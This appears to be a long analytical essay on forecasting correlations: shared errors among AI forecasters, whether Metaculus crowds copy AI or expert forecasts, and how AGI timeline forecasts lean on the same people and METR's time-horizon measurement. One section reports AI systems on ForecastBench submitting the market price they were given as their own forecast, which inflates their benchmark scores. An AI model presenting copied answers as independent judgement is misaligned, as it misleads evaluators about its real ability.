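A correlation of 0.77 is weaker evidence of shared bias than it looks, because yes/no questions produce high correlations even between forecasters who have nothing in common. Suppose two people guess probabilities without reading the questions. Their guesses are centred on 50% with a standard deviation of 20 percentage points, and each question is as likely to resolve yes as no.

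The guesses have a variance of 0.2², or 0.04, and the outcomes have a variance of 0.25, so each person's errors have a variance of 0.29. The two sets of guesses are independent, but both people's errors include the same outcomes. The correlation between their errors is therefore

0.25 / (0.04 + 0.25) = 0.86

Both guesses turn out too low when an event happens and too high when it doesn't. These two people's errors are more alike than those of Spiro's three models.

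Skilled forecasters have the same problem to a lesser degree, because some uncertainty remains however much they know. Everyone who gives a fair coin a 50% chance of heads makes exactly the same error on every toss, so their matching errors don't show whether they share a bias.

The Metaculus crowd's forecasts allow a rough correction for this. On all 568 questions, the crowd's Brier score was 0.084, while the variance of the models' errors averaged about 0.16. At a correlation of 0.77, two models share about 0.12 of that variance. If the crowd's 0.084 was unavoidable, subtracting it leaves a variance of about 0.08, of which the models shared about 0.04, a correlation of about 0.5. This assumes that the models' departures from the crowd were unrelated to the crowd's own errors, which won't be true if the models had learned some of the outcomes.

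A correlation of 0.5 would still be substantial, but it could reflect information that all the models lacked as well as shared bias. The crowd had followed the news, while the models couldn't search for it and were given only each question's title and background. If a late announcement made an event almost certain, all three models' forecasts could be too low because none of the models had access to it.

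The comparison with people has the same weakness. If individual Metaculus users scored 0.12 and departed from the crowd's forecast independently of each other, their errors on these questions would correlate at 0.70 (0.084/0.12), far above the 0.1 to 0.3 that Spiro cites. To show that AI models are more alike than people, a study would need individual people's errors on the same questions.

### Measures that avoid the problem

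*Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models* (2026) measured shared error on numerical questions rather than yes/no ones. Fifteen small models made rough estimates for questions like "how many piano tuners work in Chicago?", and their average errors on each question correlated at 0.83. A shared tendency to guess too low when the answer is huge can also inflate the correlation. After the researchers removed this trend and limited the influence of extreme answers, the correlation was still 0.60 to 0.69.

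Choosing models from different families wouldn't have reduced the bias much, since models from the same family were not detectably more alike than models from different ones. Averaging across all the models reduced their bias by 4% or less in three of four sets of results. If their biases had been independent, averaging would have cut the bias to about a quarter of its size. These were small models answering questions about existing facts, though, so the figures may not apply to the best AI forecasters.

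*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that different models' errors were substantially correlated, and more so between more accurate models. The researchers took multiple-choice questions that two models had both got wrong and counted how often they had chosen the same wrong answer. With four options, models that picked a wrong answer at random would match a third of the time. Part of the models' agreement may come from the questions, because some wrong answers are tempting to anyone.

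In *Diversity is the Strength of the AI Crowd* (2026), Aitchison, Jeen and colleagues at Mantic, an AI forecasting company, compared models' forecasts on 113 questions from a 2025 Metaculus tournament for AI systems. They measured how far apart the models' probabilities were, regardless of the outcomes. GPT-5, Gemini 3 Pro and Kimi K2.5 gave similar forecasts, while Grok 4 and a model specially trained in forecasting were further from the rest.

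The team then tried all 101 ways of taking five forecasts from the five models, with no more than three from any one. They scored each combination on a scale where always saying 50% earns 0 points and perfect foresight earns 100. The best combination used two forecasts from the specially trained model and one each from Gemini, GPT-5 and Grok. Leaving out Grok lowered the score by 1.7 points, the largest drop for any model, although Grok was only the third most accurate on its own. Leaving out GPT-5 or Gemini lowered it by less than 0.1 points, because other models could replace either of them. The exact margins are uncertain because the team chose and scored the best combination on the same questions and gave no confidence intervals.

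Averaging also helped little in *ForecastGym* (2026), where four models' mean forecast had a Brier score of 0.219, compared with 0.217 for the best single model. These studies support Spiro's view that AI models share many of their errors, though 0.77 overstates how much of the shared error is bias.

### Whether the crowd moved towards AI forecasts

Shared errors matter more if people copy them. In a second study, Spiro looked for signs of copying after OpenAI launched ChatGPT on 30 November 2022. The study used 179 Metaculus questions that were open before and after the launch. It compared the crowd's last forecast before 1 November with its first after 1 February 2023.

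To separate copying from a shared response to the news, Spiro estimated the equation

change in crowd forecast = a + b × (outcome − earlier crowd forecast) + c × (AI forecast − earlier crowd forecast)

The second term, the pull of the outcome, stands in for news, which on average moves a crowd towards what eventually happens. The third term, the pull of the AI forecast, captures any further movement towards the models. Suppose the crowd was at 40%, the AI models say 70%, and the event later happens. The outcome is then 60 points above the crowd's forecast, and the AI forecast is 30 points above it. Spiro estimated b at 0.061 and c at 0.023, so the second term raises the crowd's forecast by 3.7 points and the third raises it by 0.7. The constant, a, lowers it by 1.5 points.

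The crowd's movement correlated with the gap between the AI forecast and its own (r = 0.20, p = 0.007), but the AI coefficient was no longer statistically significant after controlling for the outcome (p = 0.36). Its 95% confidence interval ran from −0.027 to 0.073, so the crowd probably closed no more than about 7% of the gap. This is evidence against wholesale copying of these AI forecasts, but a modest influence remains possible. If the true coefficient were 0.023, a study of this size would detect it only 23% of the time. Spiro suggests that about 500 questions would be enough to detect it reliably, but the standard formula gives about 1,300 for an 80% chance.

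The study also used model forecasts that no Metaculus user could have seen at the time. Spiro asked the models in 2025, but someone forecasting in January 2023 could only have consulted an early version of ChatGPT, which may have given quite different answers. If users had copied those answers, the study would have detected it only to the extent that the old and new models agreed.

The outcome is also an imperfect substitute for news. Suppose a peace deal looked likely in January 2023 but collapsed in June. The crowd would have been right to raise its forecast in January, even though this moved it away from the eventual outcome. A model trained on news of the January talks might also give a high forecast, and c would then be positive even though no one had copied anything.

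### Biases by topic

Spiro's third study tested whether the crowd's biases had become more like those of the AI models. It measured bias on each of five topics as the average forecast minus the share of events that happened. On technology questions that resolved before ChatGPT's launch, the crowd and the models both overestimated the chance of "yes" by 25 percentage points. Across the five topics, the correlation between their biases was 0.87 for questions that resolved before the launch and −0.28 for those that resolved after it.

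Copying should have raised the correlation. Spiro suggests that the models had learned human biases from what people wrote, and that forecasters may later have corrected for them. The sample is too small to support either claim. It had 259 questions, only 60 of which resolved after the launch, and each correlation was calculated from five topics. Without the technology topic, which had 16 questions before the launch and 8 after, the first correlation falls from 0.87 to 0.55. Spiro's test of the change between the two periods gave a p-value of 0.92, so the change could easily be due to chance.

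Shared outcomes also distort these figures. If unusually few of the 16 technology questions happened to resolve yes, people and AI models would both appear too optimistic about technology by similar amounts.

### AI forecasters that can see the crowd's forecast

AI systems can also copy people. Schoenegger, Tuminauskaite and colleagues (2024), in *Wisdom of the Silicon Crowd*, gave GPT-4 and Claude 2 the questions from a Metaculus tournament that ran from October 2023 to January 2024. After each model made a forecast, the researchers showed it the human median forecast and let it revise. GPT-4's Brier score improved from 0.17 to 0.14 and Claude 2's from 0.22 to 0.15.

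The models revised their forecasts more when they started further from the human median, with correlations of 0.88 for GPT-4 and 0.87 for Claude 2. These correlations don't measure how much the models deferred to the median, since a model that always closed a tenth of the gap would have a correlation of 1. The average of a model's initial forecast and the human median was more accurate than the model's revised forecast, so the models weren't combining the two sources well.

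In *How well can large language models predict the future?*, Bastani, Kučinskas and Karger describe a clearer case of copying on ForecastBench. Half of its questions come from prediction markets and forecasting platforms, and models in its main contest can receive the market price or crowd forecast from about ten days before the deadline. GPT-4.5's forecasts correlated with those prices at 0.994, and on 26 of 122 questions it submitted the exact price it had received.

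The market price accounts for much of a typical model's score. In *The Copier Line*, a pseudonymous forum post, Dominus (2026) calculated what a forecaster would score by copying that price. On the scale used, the Brier Index, always saying 50% scores 50 and perfect foresight scores 100.

| Forecaster | Brier Index on market questions, August 2026 |
|---|---|
| ForecastBench's own models, without the price | 51.5 |
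| ForecastBench's own models, with the price | 68.1 |
| Anyone who copies the price shown | 70.9 |
| Anyone who copies the price on the day forecasts are due | 72.3 |
| Superforecasters (forecasts from 2024) | 75.6 |
| Cassi AI's best system | 76.6 |

Of the 273 entries on the leaderboard, 204 scored no higher than someone who copied the price shown. Dominus also writes that 442 of 527 entries did significantly worse than the price they saw, but that test compared them with the price on the due date, which was newer and more accurate. Cassi's system and the superforecasters came closest to beating the newer price, although neither result is significant after correcting for the number of entries tested. The superforecasters had also seen a price for each question, so even the human benchmark doesn't measure independent judgement.

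Murphy (2026), in *Agentic Forecasting with Structured Linguistic Beliefs*, compared four leading systems on questions from autumn 2025. All four used the crowd's figure on market questions, and none did significantly better than submitting that figure unchanged. On questions about economic data, conflicts and other statistics, which have no market price to copy, Murphy's system and xAI's Grok clearly beat a forecast based on past frequencies. AI systems therefore have forecasting skill of their own, but their scores on market questions are poor evidence of it.

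Removing the market price from the prompt doesn't guarantee an independent forecast. Paleka, Goel and colleagues (2025), in *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters*, warn that models may have seen human forecasts in training or may find them through a search. Manifold's traders, for example, had been betting since May 2023 on whether AI would win a medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad by the end of 2025. A system that copies their price will match their accuracy, but the comparison won't show whether it can forecast independently.

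The same thing can happen when AI systems forecast official decisions. Good Judgment's *Not So Fast* describes a *Financial Times* test in which an AI system was as accurate as the market at predicting American interest rates. According to the system's explanation of one forecast, it had "relied heavily on market-based trackers". Good Judgment sells superforecasters' services and so has an interest in the comparison, but the explanation is direct evidence of a shared source.

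A better test of independence is whether adding the AI forecast to the market price makes the price more accurate. In *AIA Forecaster* (2025), the best blend for heavily traded markets put about a third of the weight on the AI system and was more accurate than either source alone. In *ForecastGym*, even a blend with only 20% of the weight on the models scored 0.179, slightly worse than the market's 0.176. Some AI systems' forecasts evidently contain information that the market price doesn't, but matching the market's accuracy isn't enough to show that a system's forecasts do.

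### Why people may copy AI more in 2026

In early 2023, Metaculus users had little reason to defer to a chatbot. The crowd was far more accurate than even the newer models in Spiro's study, with a Brier score of 0.084 compared with 0.161 for the best model. The leading systems of 2026 can search for recent news and rival the best human forecasters, so a sensible user would now give them considerable weight, as they would a good expert report.

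AI forecasts can still enter Metaculus' Community Prediction when bots are excluded, because people can submit an AI's forecast as their own. *LLM-based Agents for Forecasting and Prediction* (2026), a survey, cites an experiment in which AI assistance made people's forecasts more accurate even when the researchers had told the assistant to be overconfident. The experiment didn't establish whether people copied the assistant or reasoned better with its help.

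If AI systems also read the crowd's forecast, the crowd and the systems influence each other. Suppose the crowd gives an event a 50% chance and an AI system gives it 30%. The system moves halfway to the crowd, to 40%, and then the crowd moves halfway to the system, to 45%. If they keep taking turns, they soon agree on about 43%. That figure may well be more accurate than either starting point, but their agreement adds no evidence for it.

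People and AI systems may also make the same mistakes about AI itself. Astral Codex Ten's November post reports that the best human and AI forecasters have underestimated AI progress every year. For example, in the summer of 2026 they gave a 5% chance that AI would solve a Millennium Prize Problem that year. Some experts think these misses should count as one large error, because AI's abilities tend to advance together. If so, an AI system that shares the superforecasters' view of AGI would add little support for that view.

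Asking an AI system to adopt a different view doesn't produce an independent forecast either. Experts at the Forecasting Research Institute told the blog that a system instructed to assume fast progress gives higher estimates on every question about AI, without working out what fast progress would imply.

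## The people, sources and measurements that AI timeline forecasts share

In *When reporting AI timelines, be clear who you're deferring to*, Clarke (2022) suspected that few of the people who quote an AI timeline have worked one out themselves. If so, everyone might be adjusting to everyone else's dates as though each were independent, when all of them came from "the same (e.g.) ten people". He was writing on the Effective Altruism Forum, a discussion site whose users often debate when AGI will arrive.

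A crowd that copies ten people is worth at most ten forecasts, and fewer if some of the ten attract more followers. Suppose 100 people each copy one of ten equally accurate, independent forecasters. If every forecaster has ten followers, the crowd's average is worth ten forecasts. If 40 people copy one forecaster and the other 60 are spread evenly over the remaining nine, it is worth only five. (The effective number here is one divided by the sum of the squared shares.)

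A commenter under Clarke's post recalled hearing from more than a dozen people in 2018 that AI would soon reach a certain threshold. When asked why they believed this, they said that smart people they trusted had told them so. The commenter spoke to a couple of those smart people, who had heard it from others and from Demis Hassabis, the head of the AI company DeepMind. Hassabis turned out to be right about a year later. The dozen people did well to believe him, but it would have been a serious mistake to count them as a dozen separate sources.

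### Whom people say they follow

Clarke and McCaffary (2023), in *Deference on AI timelines*, tried to find out who the ten people were. In October 2022, 91 users of the Effective Altruism Forum and a related site, LessWrong, ranked the three people they deferred to most on AI timelines. The respondents themselves and Ajeya Cotra, then a researcher at the grantmaker Open Philanthropy, were each at least twice as common as any other answer. Cotra wrote the 2020 "biological anchors" report, which used comparisons with the brain and with evolution to estimate how much computing power training a transformative AI would take, and when someone could afford it.

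Daniel Kokotajlo, Paul Christiano, Eliezer Yudkowsky and Holden Karnofsky came next, each with about twice as many mentions as anyone below them. Clarke and McCaffary grouped people whose views rest on similar assumptions or arguments. They put Cotra, Karnofsky and Christiano in one cluster, Yudkowsky and his research institute, MIRI, in another, and Kokotajlo in a third by himself. The five most-mentioned people therefore formed only three clusters, though the researchers said other groupings were possible.

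The survey can't show how common deference is, because anyone could answer and people with their own views may have been keener to. One commenter suggested that some respondents would be embarrassed to admit, even to themselves, that they had no view of their own. Another suspected that the less popular people on the list were deferring to the more popular ones. The survey also didn't record how much weight respondents gave each person, so its results don't distinguish someone who copied Cotra's date from someone who moved slightly towards it.

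Having one's own view is also hard to define. Clarke's post gives the example of someone who spends 30 minutes putting their own numbers into Cotra's model and gets 2030. That person could truthfully answer "myself" or "Cotra". In reply to a comment, Clarke wrote that accepting a convincing argument isn't deference. A commenter objected that people often can't tell whether an argument convinced them. The commenter's explanation was that they hear a date with technical reasons for it and believe the reasons persuaded them, when they were really trusting the speaker, who may have left out the counterarguments.

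Nobody seems to have repeated the survey. It closed before ChatGPT launched and well before *AI 2027* came out, so it is a poor guide to whom people follow now.

### Five judgements in one review

In a literature review that used forecasts from around the end of 2022, Epoch AI weighted some of the same people as if they were separate sources. Eight staff members rated how much they trusted each of five judgements about when transformative AI or AGI would arrive.

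| Judgement | Median date | Average weight | Lowest and highest weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Samotsvety, a team of successful forecasters | 2043 | 0.40 | 0.24 and 0.55 |
| Metaculus | 2039 | 0.23 | 0.14 and 0.40 |
| Cotra | 2040 | 0.17 | 0.05 and 0.47 |
| Karnofsky | 2060 | 0.12 | 0.02 and 0.25 |
| AI Impacts survey of 2022 | 2059 | 0.08 | 0.01 and 0.18 |

The combined median was 2045, but several of these judgements overlap. Cotra got her date by updating her biological anchors report. Karnofsky, who helped run Open Philanthropy, drew on several published models. His summary of the evidence includes Cotra's report and an earlier survey of AI researchers. Samotsvety chose its members partly for their success on Metaculus.

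If the five judgements were independent and equally accurate, an average with these weights would be as informative as 3.8 independent forecasts. Counting Cotra and Karnofsky as one source would lower that to 3.3, and also counting Metaculus and Samotsvety as one would lower it to 2.1. The true figure is probably between 2.1 and 3.8, because neither pair fully shared its evidence. Using the same report didn't make Cotra and Karnofsky agree, since their medians were 20 years apart.

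The overlap barely affected the combined forecast. Epoch's weights give a 57% chance of transformative AI by 2050, and leaving out both Cotra and Karnofsky and rescaling the other weights raises this to 59%. Double counting would mainly have misled readers who became more confident because they thought the five sources were independent.

Epoch sensibly listed explicit models separately from judgements, because people may already have used the models to form their judgements. Cotra's report had the largest weight among the models, at 0.50. Anyone who merged the two lists would count it three times: once as a model, once in Cotra's judgement and once in Karnofsky's. Across the eight staff members, trust in the report correlated with trust in Cotra at about 0.6.

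The review warns that its sources define AI differently, that staff had to fit curves to fill in missing dates, and that the weights only roughly reflect how much the team trusted each source. It left out forecasts that came with little explanation, including Kokotajlo's, although he was one of the people the forum users followed most.

### People who appear in several forecasts

Eli Lifland, a co-author of *AI 2027*, has also forecast with Samotsvety and on Metaculus, where he once ranked tenth on the leaderboard. According to Longterm Wiki's *Eli Lifland*, a machine-written entry and so a weak source, he co-leads Samotsvety. Someone who compares Metaculus, Samotsvety and AI Futures could therefore be counting his view three times. His view would hardly affect the Metaculus result, since the most recent of 1,900 forecasts carries only about 1% of the weight, but one person's view matters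 much more in a team of eight.

The forecasting company FutureSearch is even more closely connected to *AI 2027*. According to FutureSearch's *AI 2027 Update* (2026), its forecasters met in Berkeley with Kokotajlo and Lifland, who explained their models, and then adapted those models to produce their own dates. FutureSearch is listed as a co-author of the resulting timeline forecast. Dan Schwarz, who runs the company, used to work at Metaculus.

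These connections are easy to miss in a chart of forecasts. FutureSearch's *How long until AI automates all cognitive labor?* (2026) charts dates from 15 people and groups. Five of them worked on *AI 2027* or its timeline forecast: Kokotajlo, Lifland, Thomas Larsen, Nikola Jurkovic and FutureSearch itself. The chart also includes Cotra, who now works at METR, which produced the time-horizon measurements that the *AI 2027* team used.

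For its *Forecasting the Impacts of AI R&D Acceleration* (2025), METR also worked with the organisation that runs LEAP to survey eight experts in AI forecasting and ten superforecasters about what would happen if AI sped up AI research. Working together gives both organisations similar ideas about which questions to ask, though it doesn't mean that LEAP's panelists share METR's views.

### One measurement behind many dates

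METR's time horizon has become the most widely used measurement in this group of forecasts. On episode 50 of the AXRP podcast (2026), Lifland called it "the most useful thing" for extrapolating towards AGI. A year before *AI 2027* came out, his median date for AGI was in the mid-2030s. By the time he had finished a forecast based mainly on the time horizon, his median was around 2031.

Lifland and Jurkovic (2025), in *Timelines Forecast*, used the measurement to predict when a superhuman coder would arrive, meaning an AI that can do any coding task that the best engineer at a leading AI company can, but much faster and more cheaply. They started from a time horizon of 15 minutes at 80% success in March 2025 and estimated that it was doubling every 4.5 months. Jurkovic's median estimate of the time horizon a superhuman coder would need was six weeks of work, while Lifland's was ten years.

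Ten years of work is about 20,000 hours, or 80,000 times as long as 15 minutes. Getting there takes 16.3 doublings, or just over six years at 4.5 months each. Lifland and Jurkovic thought it almost as likely as not that the doublings would speed up, each taking 10% less time than the last. The table shows when AI would reach the required horizon under each assumption, before the model's other adjustments.

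| Horizon needed | Every doubling takes 4.5 months | Each doubling is 10% shorter than the last |
|---|---|---|
| Six weeks of work (Jurkovic) | late 2028 | summer 2027 |
| Ten years of work (Lifland) | spring 2031 | spring 2028 |

The same measurement leads to dates almost four years apart, depending on two judgements that forecasters can't settle with METR's data. The full model also assumed that AI would speed up its own development, and gave both forecasters a median of 2027.

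Lifland and Jurkovic's second method began with RE-Bench, a set of AI research tasks from METR, and estimated how long it would take to get from high scores on those tasks to a superhuman coder. The largest single step in Lifland's version was again the growth of the time horizon, so the method wasn't an independent check. A mistake in the code also made the median about nine months too early. FutureSearch used the published code to test its own assumptions, so the mistake may have affected its dates as well.

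If METR's tasks made AI look four times as capable as it is in real jobs, reaching the required horizon would take two more doublings, and every date in the middle column would be nine months too early. An error in the doubling time would move the dates further. If it were seven months, as METR originally estimated, Jurkovic's date in that column would be about two years later and Lifland's more than three years later. Averaging their forecasts wouldn't remove either error.

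The measurement has also become less precise as AI has improved. In Planned Obsolescence (2026), Cotra reports that METR estimated a 50% time horizon of about 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6, with a 95% confidence interval from 5.3 to 66 hours. That range spans 3.6 doublings, or 16 months of progress at the pace Lifland and Jurkovic assumed. METR had only 19 software tasks that would take a person more than eight hours.

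Other forecasters use the measurement too. In Redwood Research's *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)* (2025), Ryan Greenblatt suggested that AI might start to speed up AI research substantially once its time horizon reached a month. He gave AI a 15% chance of fully automating such research by the start of 2029. Cotra used METR's trend to forecast the time horizon itself. In January 2026 she expected it to reach 24 hours by the end of the year, slightly more than the long-run trend implied. She raised this to over 100 hours after the result for Opus 4.6.

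### Borrowing a measurement or a conclusion

Forecasters can have good reason to rely on the same measurement. If METR's is the best available, those who ignored it to stay independent would probably become less accurate. Forecasters who use it can still check it, give it less weight or disagree about what follows from it, as Lifland and Jurkovic did. Someone who instead adopts another forecaster's date also accepts that forecaster's judgements about the measurement, often without knowing what they were.

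Kokotajlo's latest forecast combines the two. *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) describes a simple model based on "coding uplift", the factor by which AI speeds up programmers at AI companies. Kokotajlo puts uplift at 2 now and thinks it would reach about 20 when coding is fully automated. He assumes that uplift minus one grows exponentially. That quantity has to rise from 1 to 19, which takes 4.2 doublings.

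The AI Futures team calculated a doubling time of about 3.5 months from surveys of staff at the AI company Anthropic. Kokotajlo used five months because he was "partly deferring" to Lifland and Greenblatt, who thought progress was slower. With a doubling time of 3.5 months, the model would predict full automation of coding in late 2027. With five months, it predicts spring 2028, so deferring to them moved his result about six months later.

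AI Futures now also makes forecasts from AI companies' revenue, and gives coding uplift more weight than the time horizon. Kokotajlo was struck that the three methods gave almost the same date "independently". But he chose the settings for all three, and they feed into the same larger model, with the same assumptions about growth in computing power. The update acknowledges that its authors may have unconsciously chosen settings that fitted their existing views, although they tried not to look at the results first. Agreement between the methods is therefore weaker evidence than agreement between three people working separately.

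*The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel*, which draws on 1.7 million words of LEAP participants' reasoning, includes another example of a borrowed conclusion. Panelists who gave high forecasts for AI helping to solve a Millennium Prize Problem often cited Hassabis's January 2025 claim that his company was close to solving one. Panelists with low forecasts mostly didn't mention the claim, or dismissed it as corporate talk. Hassabis may have had private information, but the panelists who relied on his claim were all relying on one person.

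It is less clear how much LEAP's date for AGI depends on METR. The Forecasting Research Institute asked panelists about METR's time horizon in the same survey as AGI, so they at least knew about the measurement. But the experts' date for AGI is twenty years after their date for eight-hour tasks, which suggests that most of them didn't simply extend METR's trend to AGI. METR's influence on the Metaculus forecast is even harder to judge. Many Metaculus users probably follow METR and read expert reports, but the forecast doesn't include their reasons or show which of them changed their dates as a result.

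The table lists the links. A link is "documented" if the forecaster or a review of the forecast describes it, and "inferred" if it is plausible but nobody has shown that it affected the forecast date.

| Forecast | What it uses | Type of source | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| Karnofsky | Cotra's report and other models | other people's models | documented by Epoch AI |
| Samotsvety, 2022–23 | models that project inputs to AI research | other people's models | Epoch AI's interpretation; use of Cotra's report inferred |
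| Lifland and Jurkovic, 2025 | METR's time horizon and RE-Bench | measurements | documented by Lifland and Jurkovic |
| FutureSearch, 2025 | the same measurements and AI Futures' models | measurements and method | documented by FutureSearch |
| Greenblatt, 2025 | time horizons | measurement | documented by Redwood Research |
| Cotra, 2026 | METR's trend, for her time-horizon forecast | measurement | documented by Planned Obsolescence |
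| Kokotajlo, August 2026 | METR's time horizon, staff surveys and revenue | measurements | documented by *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* |
| Kokotajlo, August 2026 | Lifland's and Greenblatt's views on the pace of uplift | other people's conclusions | documented by *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* |
| LEAP, 2026 | METR's time horizon, for AGI dates | measurement | inferred |
| Metaculus, 2026 | METR's time horizon and expert reports | measurement and conclusions | inferred |

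The best-documented links are among a small group of forecasters who publish their reasoning in detail. Others may copy more, but their copying is harder to trace because they explain less.

### Forecasters who discount the crowd

Some of these forecasters explicitly reject following surveys or crowds. AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025) says that experts are nowhere near a consensus and that most don't seem to have thought much about when AGI will arrive. Its authors point to how much question wording changed the answers in the 2023 AI Impacts survey. They mention an aggregate of Metaculus and Manifold forecasts that gave AGI a 50% chance by 2030, but conclude that they need to form their own view.

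Lifland had earlier written that he gave little weight to Metaculus on AI, because the site rewards quick forecasts on many questions. A commenter on the deference survey agreed with him and was pleased that few respondents had named Metaculus. Epoch's staff gave the AI Impacts survey the lowest average weight of the five judgements. If these people agree with a crowd or a survey, they probably didn't copy it. But the crowd may have copied them, and all of them may have used the same measurements.

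FutureSearch's forecast is good evidence that people can share data and a method without reaching the same conclusion. Schwarz writes in *Superhuman Coding in AI 2027* that his team accepted AI Futures' estimate of when AI would master RE-Bench but expected the remaining steps to take much longer. The additions included 14 more months for AI to learn to work without outside feedback and 10 more for unforeseen difficulties. His team's median for a superhuman coder was 2033, compared with 2030 for Lifland and 2028 for Jurkovic. Schwarz also describes his team's dates as fairly close to similar crowd forecasts. He explains the difference from AI Futures step by step, so readers can check whether he had his own reasons for it.

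Forecasters can also try to keep other people's views out of the dates they publish. In a footnote published with *Broad Timelines*, one forecaster says the stated probabilities are close to a personal view, before any deference, "to avoid deference cascades". Deferring to others would make that forecaster's median somewhat later. The forecaster adds that the personal view is hard to separate from other people's views, because it came from talking to many people.

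Forecasters can also share a habit of refusing to defer. A commenter on Clarke's post warned of "anti-deference", in which people who worry about AI dismiss sceptics such as the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus, or ignore whole fields such as cognitive science and the history of technology. Two forecasters who ignore the same field could be wrong in the same direction even if neither has read the other's work.

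## Whether crowd forecasts move after expert reports

Metaculus records when its users change their AGI dates, but not why. Several people who write expert reports have also made dated forecasts, some as early as 2018. If the crowd copies these experts, its date should move towards theirs after they publish.

### The record since 2020

The table gives median dates. Kokotajlo's and Lifland's dates up to January 2026 come from AI Futures Project's *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027* (2026), which gathers them from old posts, comments and survey answers. Some cells are empty because published readings of the Metaculus questions are incomplete.

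| When | Metaculus, weakly general AI | Metaculus, first general AI | Kokotajlo, AGI | Lifland, AGI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Early 2020 | about 2050 | | about 2050 | |
| Second half of 2022 | 2028 | 2040 | 2027 | 2050 |
| Around the start of 2025 | | July 2031 | 2027 | 2032 |
| April 2025 | | | 2028 | 2031 |
| November 2025 | November 2027 | | 2030 | 2035 |
| January 2026 | | November 2033 | December 2030 | January 2035 |
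| April 2026 | | 2033 | about mid-2029 | about mid-2033 |
| June or July 2026 | August 2028 | February 2033 | | |
| October 2026 | September 2027 | November 2030 | | |

The early entries in the table are approximate. In 2020 Kokotajlo gave a 40% chance of human-level AI by 2040, and the table's 2050 is a later guess at the median that forecast implied. He and Lifland also use a more demanding definition of AGI than Metaculus does. For them, a system counts as AGI only if it can match or beat the best human specialists in nearly every kind of mental work.

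The crowd's date for weakly general AI fell fastest in 2022, from 2042 in the spring to 2028 by the end of October. The Decoder's *Forecasting community Metaculus predicts human-like AI by 2026* reported a median of January 2026, about 25 years earlier than the forecast of early 2020. DALL-E 2, PaLM and Chinchilla, three much-discussed AI systems, appeared within a few weeks in the spring of 2022. In the same weeks, Yudkowsky published a widely read essay that treated humanity's survival as unlikely. The crowd therefore received new evidence and an expert's opinion at almost the same time, so their effects are hard to separate, as is usually the case in this record.

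During 2025 most forecast dates moved later. In *What the hell happened with AGI timelines in 2025* (2026), Rob Wiblin, who hosts the 80,000 Hours podcast, gives several reasons, though he isn't very confident that they are the right explanation. People had hoped that "reasoning models", which work through a problem at length before answering, would carry their skill at mathematics and coding over to messier work, but this mostly didn't happen. Much of the models' improvement also seemed to come from giving them more time to think, which companies can't keep increasing at the same rate without far more computer chips.

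In 2026, forecast dates then moved earlier. Many programmers had concluded from Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 in December 2025 that AI could finish substantial projects alone, and AI companies' revenue grew faster than almost anyone had expected. Wiblin says in *What the hell happened with AGI timelines in 2026* (2026), recorded in July, that his own dates had moved about a year earlier. He thinks this is typical of people who follow the subject closely, "at least the ones who I read".

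FutureSearch's tracker shows the same reversal among individuals. In 2025, Kokotajlo, Lifland, Anthropic head Dario Amodei, forecaster Peter Wildeford and the Metaculus crowd all moved their dates later. Only Benjamin Todd of 80,000 Hours moved his earlier. Between January and April 2026, everyone who changed their date moved it earlier, including the tracker's author.

This unanimity is less impressive than it sounds, because the tracker can't include people who reconsidered and kept their date without saying so. It also rounds every forecast to one of four points in time, so some changes from January 2026 appear under "late 2025". Readers can see whether people moved their dates earlier or later in each period, but not who changed theirs first.

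### Moving towards the experts, or alongside them

Someone who copies another person's date, even partly, moves towards it, so we can check for copying without exact timing. At the start of 2025, the crowd's date for general AI was July 2031 and Kokotajlo's was 2027. A year later, Kokotajlo's date had moved to December 2030, which was still earlier than the crowd's original date. Copying him should have made the crowd's date earlier, but it became more than two years later. Copying could explain this only if the crowd's date had become earlier than his at some point between the two readings.

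Copying Lifland would at least have moved the crowd's forecast in the right direction, since his date was 2033 by July 2025 and 2035 by November. But for copying him to move the crowd's date from July 2031 to November 2033, the crowd would have had to close two-thirds of its gap with him. Private forecasters in the smaller western European countries closed about a tenth of their gap with the IMF.

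Before 2025, the crowd looks more like it was following expert forecasts. Between October 2022 and the start of 2025, its date for general AI moved about nine years earlier, while Kokotajlo's stayed at 2027 from December 2022 onwards. The crowd closed roughly two-thirds of its gap with him in just over two years. However, it may have been reacting to AI progress, since ChatGPT and GPT-4 came out in that period. Lifland's date moved 18 years earlier, and he attributes part of that change to AI progressing faster than he expected.

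People can also copy the change in an expert's forecast instead of the date. A reader who finds Kokotajlo far too optimistic may still take it seriously when he pushes his forecast back three years, and push their own back too. The FutureSearch tracker uses other people's changes in much this way. If many forecasters do this, the crowd will move in parallel with the experts without getting closer to them. Shared news has the same effect, so we can't tell from the parallel movement in 2025 which of the two occurred.

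### When the crowd went the other way

One Metaculus question seems to be clear evidence against the idea that crowd forecasts follow expert reports. Between November 2025 and July 2026, the median date for weakly general AI moved from November 2027 to August 2028, a delay of nine months. In April 2026, Kokotajlo and Lifland moved their AGI dates earlier by about a year and a half.

But the crowd's forecast could have moved just because time passed. When a month passes without the event, a forecaster who updates has to spread that month's probability over later months. The median then moves later even if the forecaster's view of AI hasn't changed.

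An undated copy of Metaculus' *When will the first weakly general AI system be devised* also has a median of November 2027, with quartiles of December 2025 and June 2032. Drawing straight lines between those dates puts about 8% of the probability between mid-December 2025 and late July 2026. Removing that 8% and scaling up the rest moves the median to August 2028, which was Metaculus' median in July. The close match is partly luck, because the lines are crude and the copy may come from a different month. The calculation also keeps the quarter of the probability before mid-December 2025, some of which may come from users who think a system has already passed the tests. Even so, the median could have moved later without users becoming more pessimistic about AI.

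The crowd's forecast on the other question, the date of general AI, moved in the experts' direction, from November 2033 in January to February 2033 in June. The passage of time alone affects this forecast less, since few users expected general AI within those months. The two forecasts moved about nine months in opposite directions, and neither shift is good evidence for or against copying.

A larger shift came between June and October 2026, when the Metaculus date for general AI moved 27 months earlier. According to *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, the AI Futures authors' dates had moved only slightly earlier in August. Metaculus users who copied that change would have moved their forecasts only slightly, so most of the shift must have had another cause, unless users were catching up with the experts' much earlier dates. From August onwards, the two series also measure different things, because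 the AI Futures forecasts now assume that AI develops as fast as is technically feasible, with no government slowing it down, while Metaculus asks when general AI will actually arrive.

### AI 2027 as an event study

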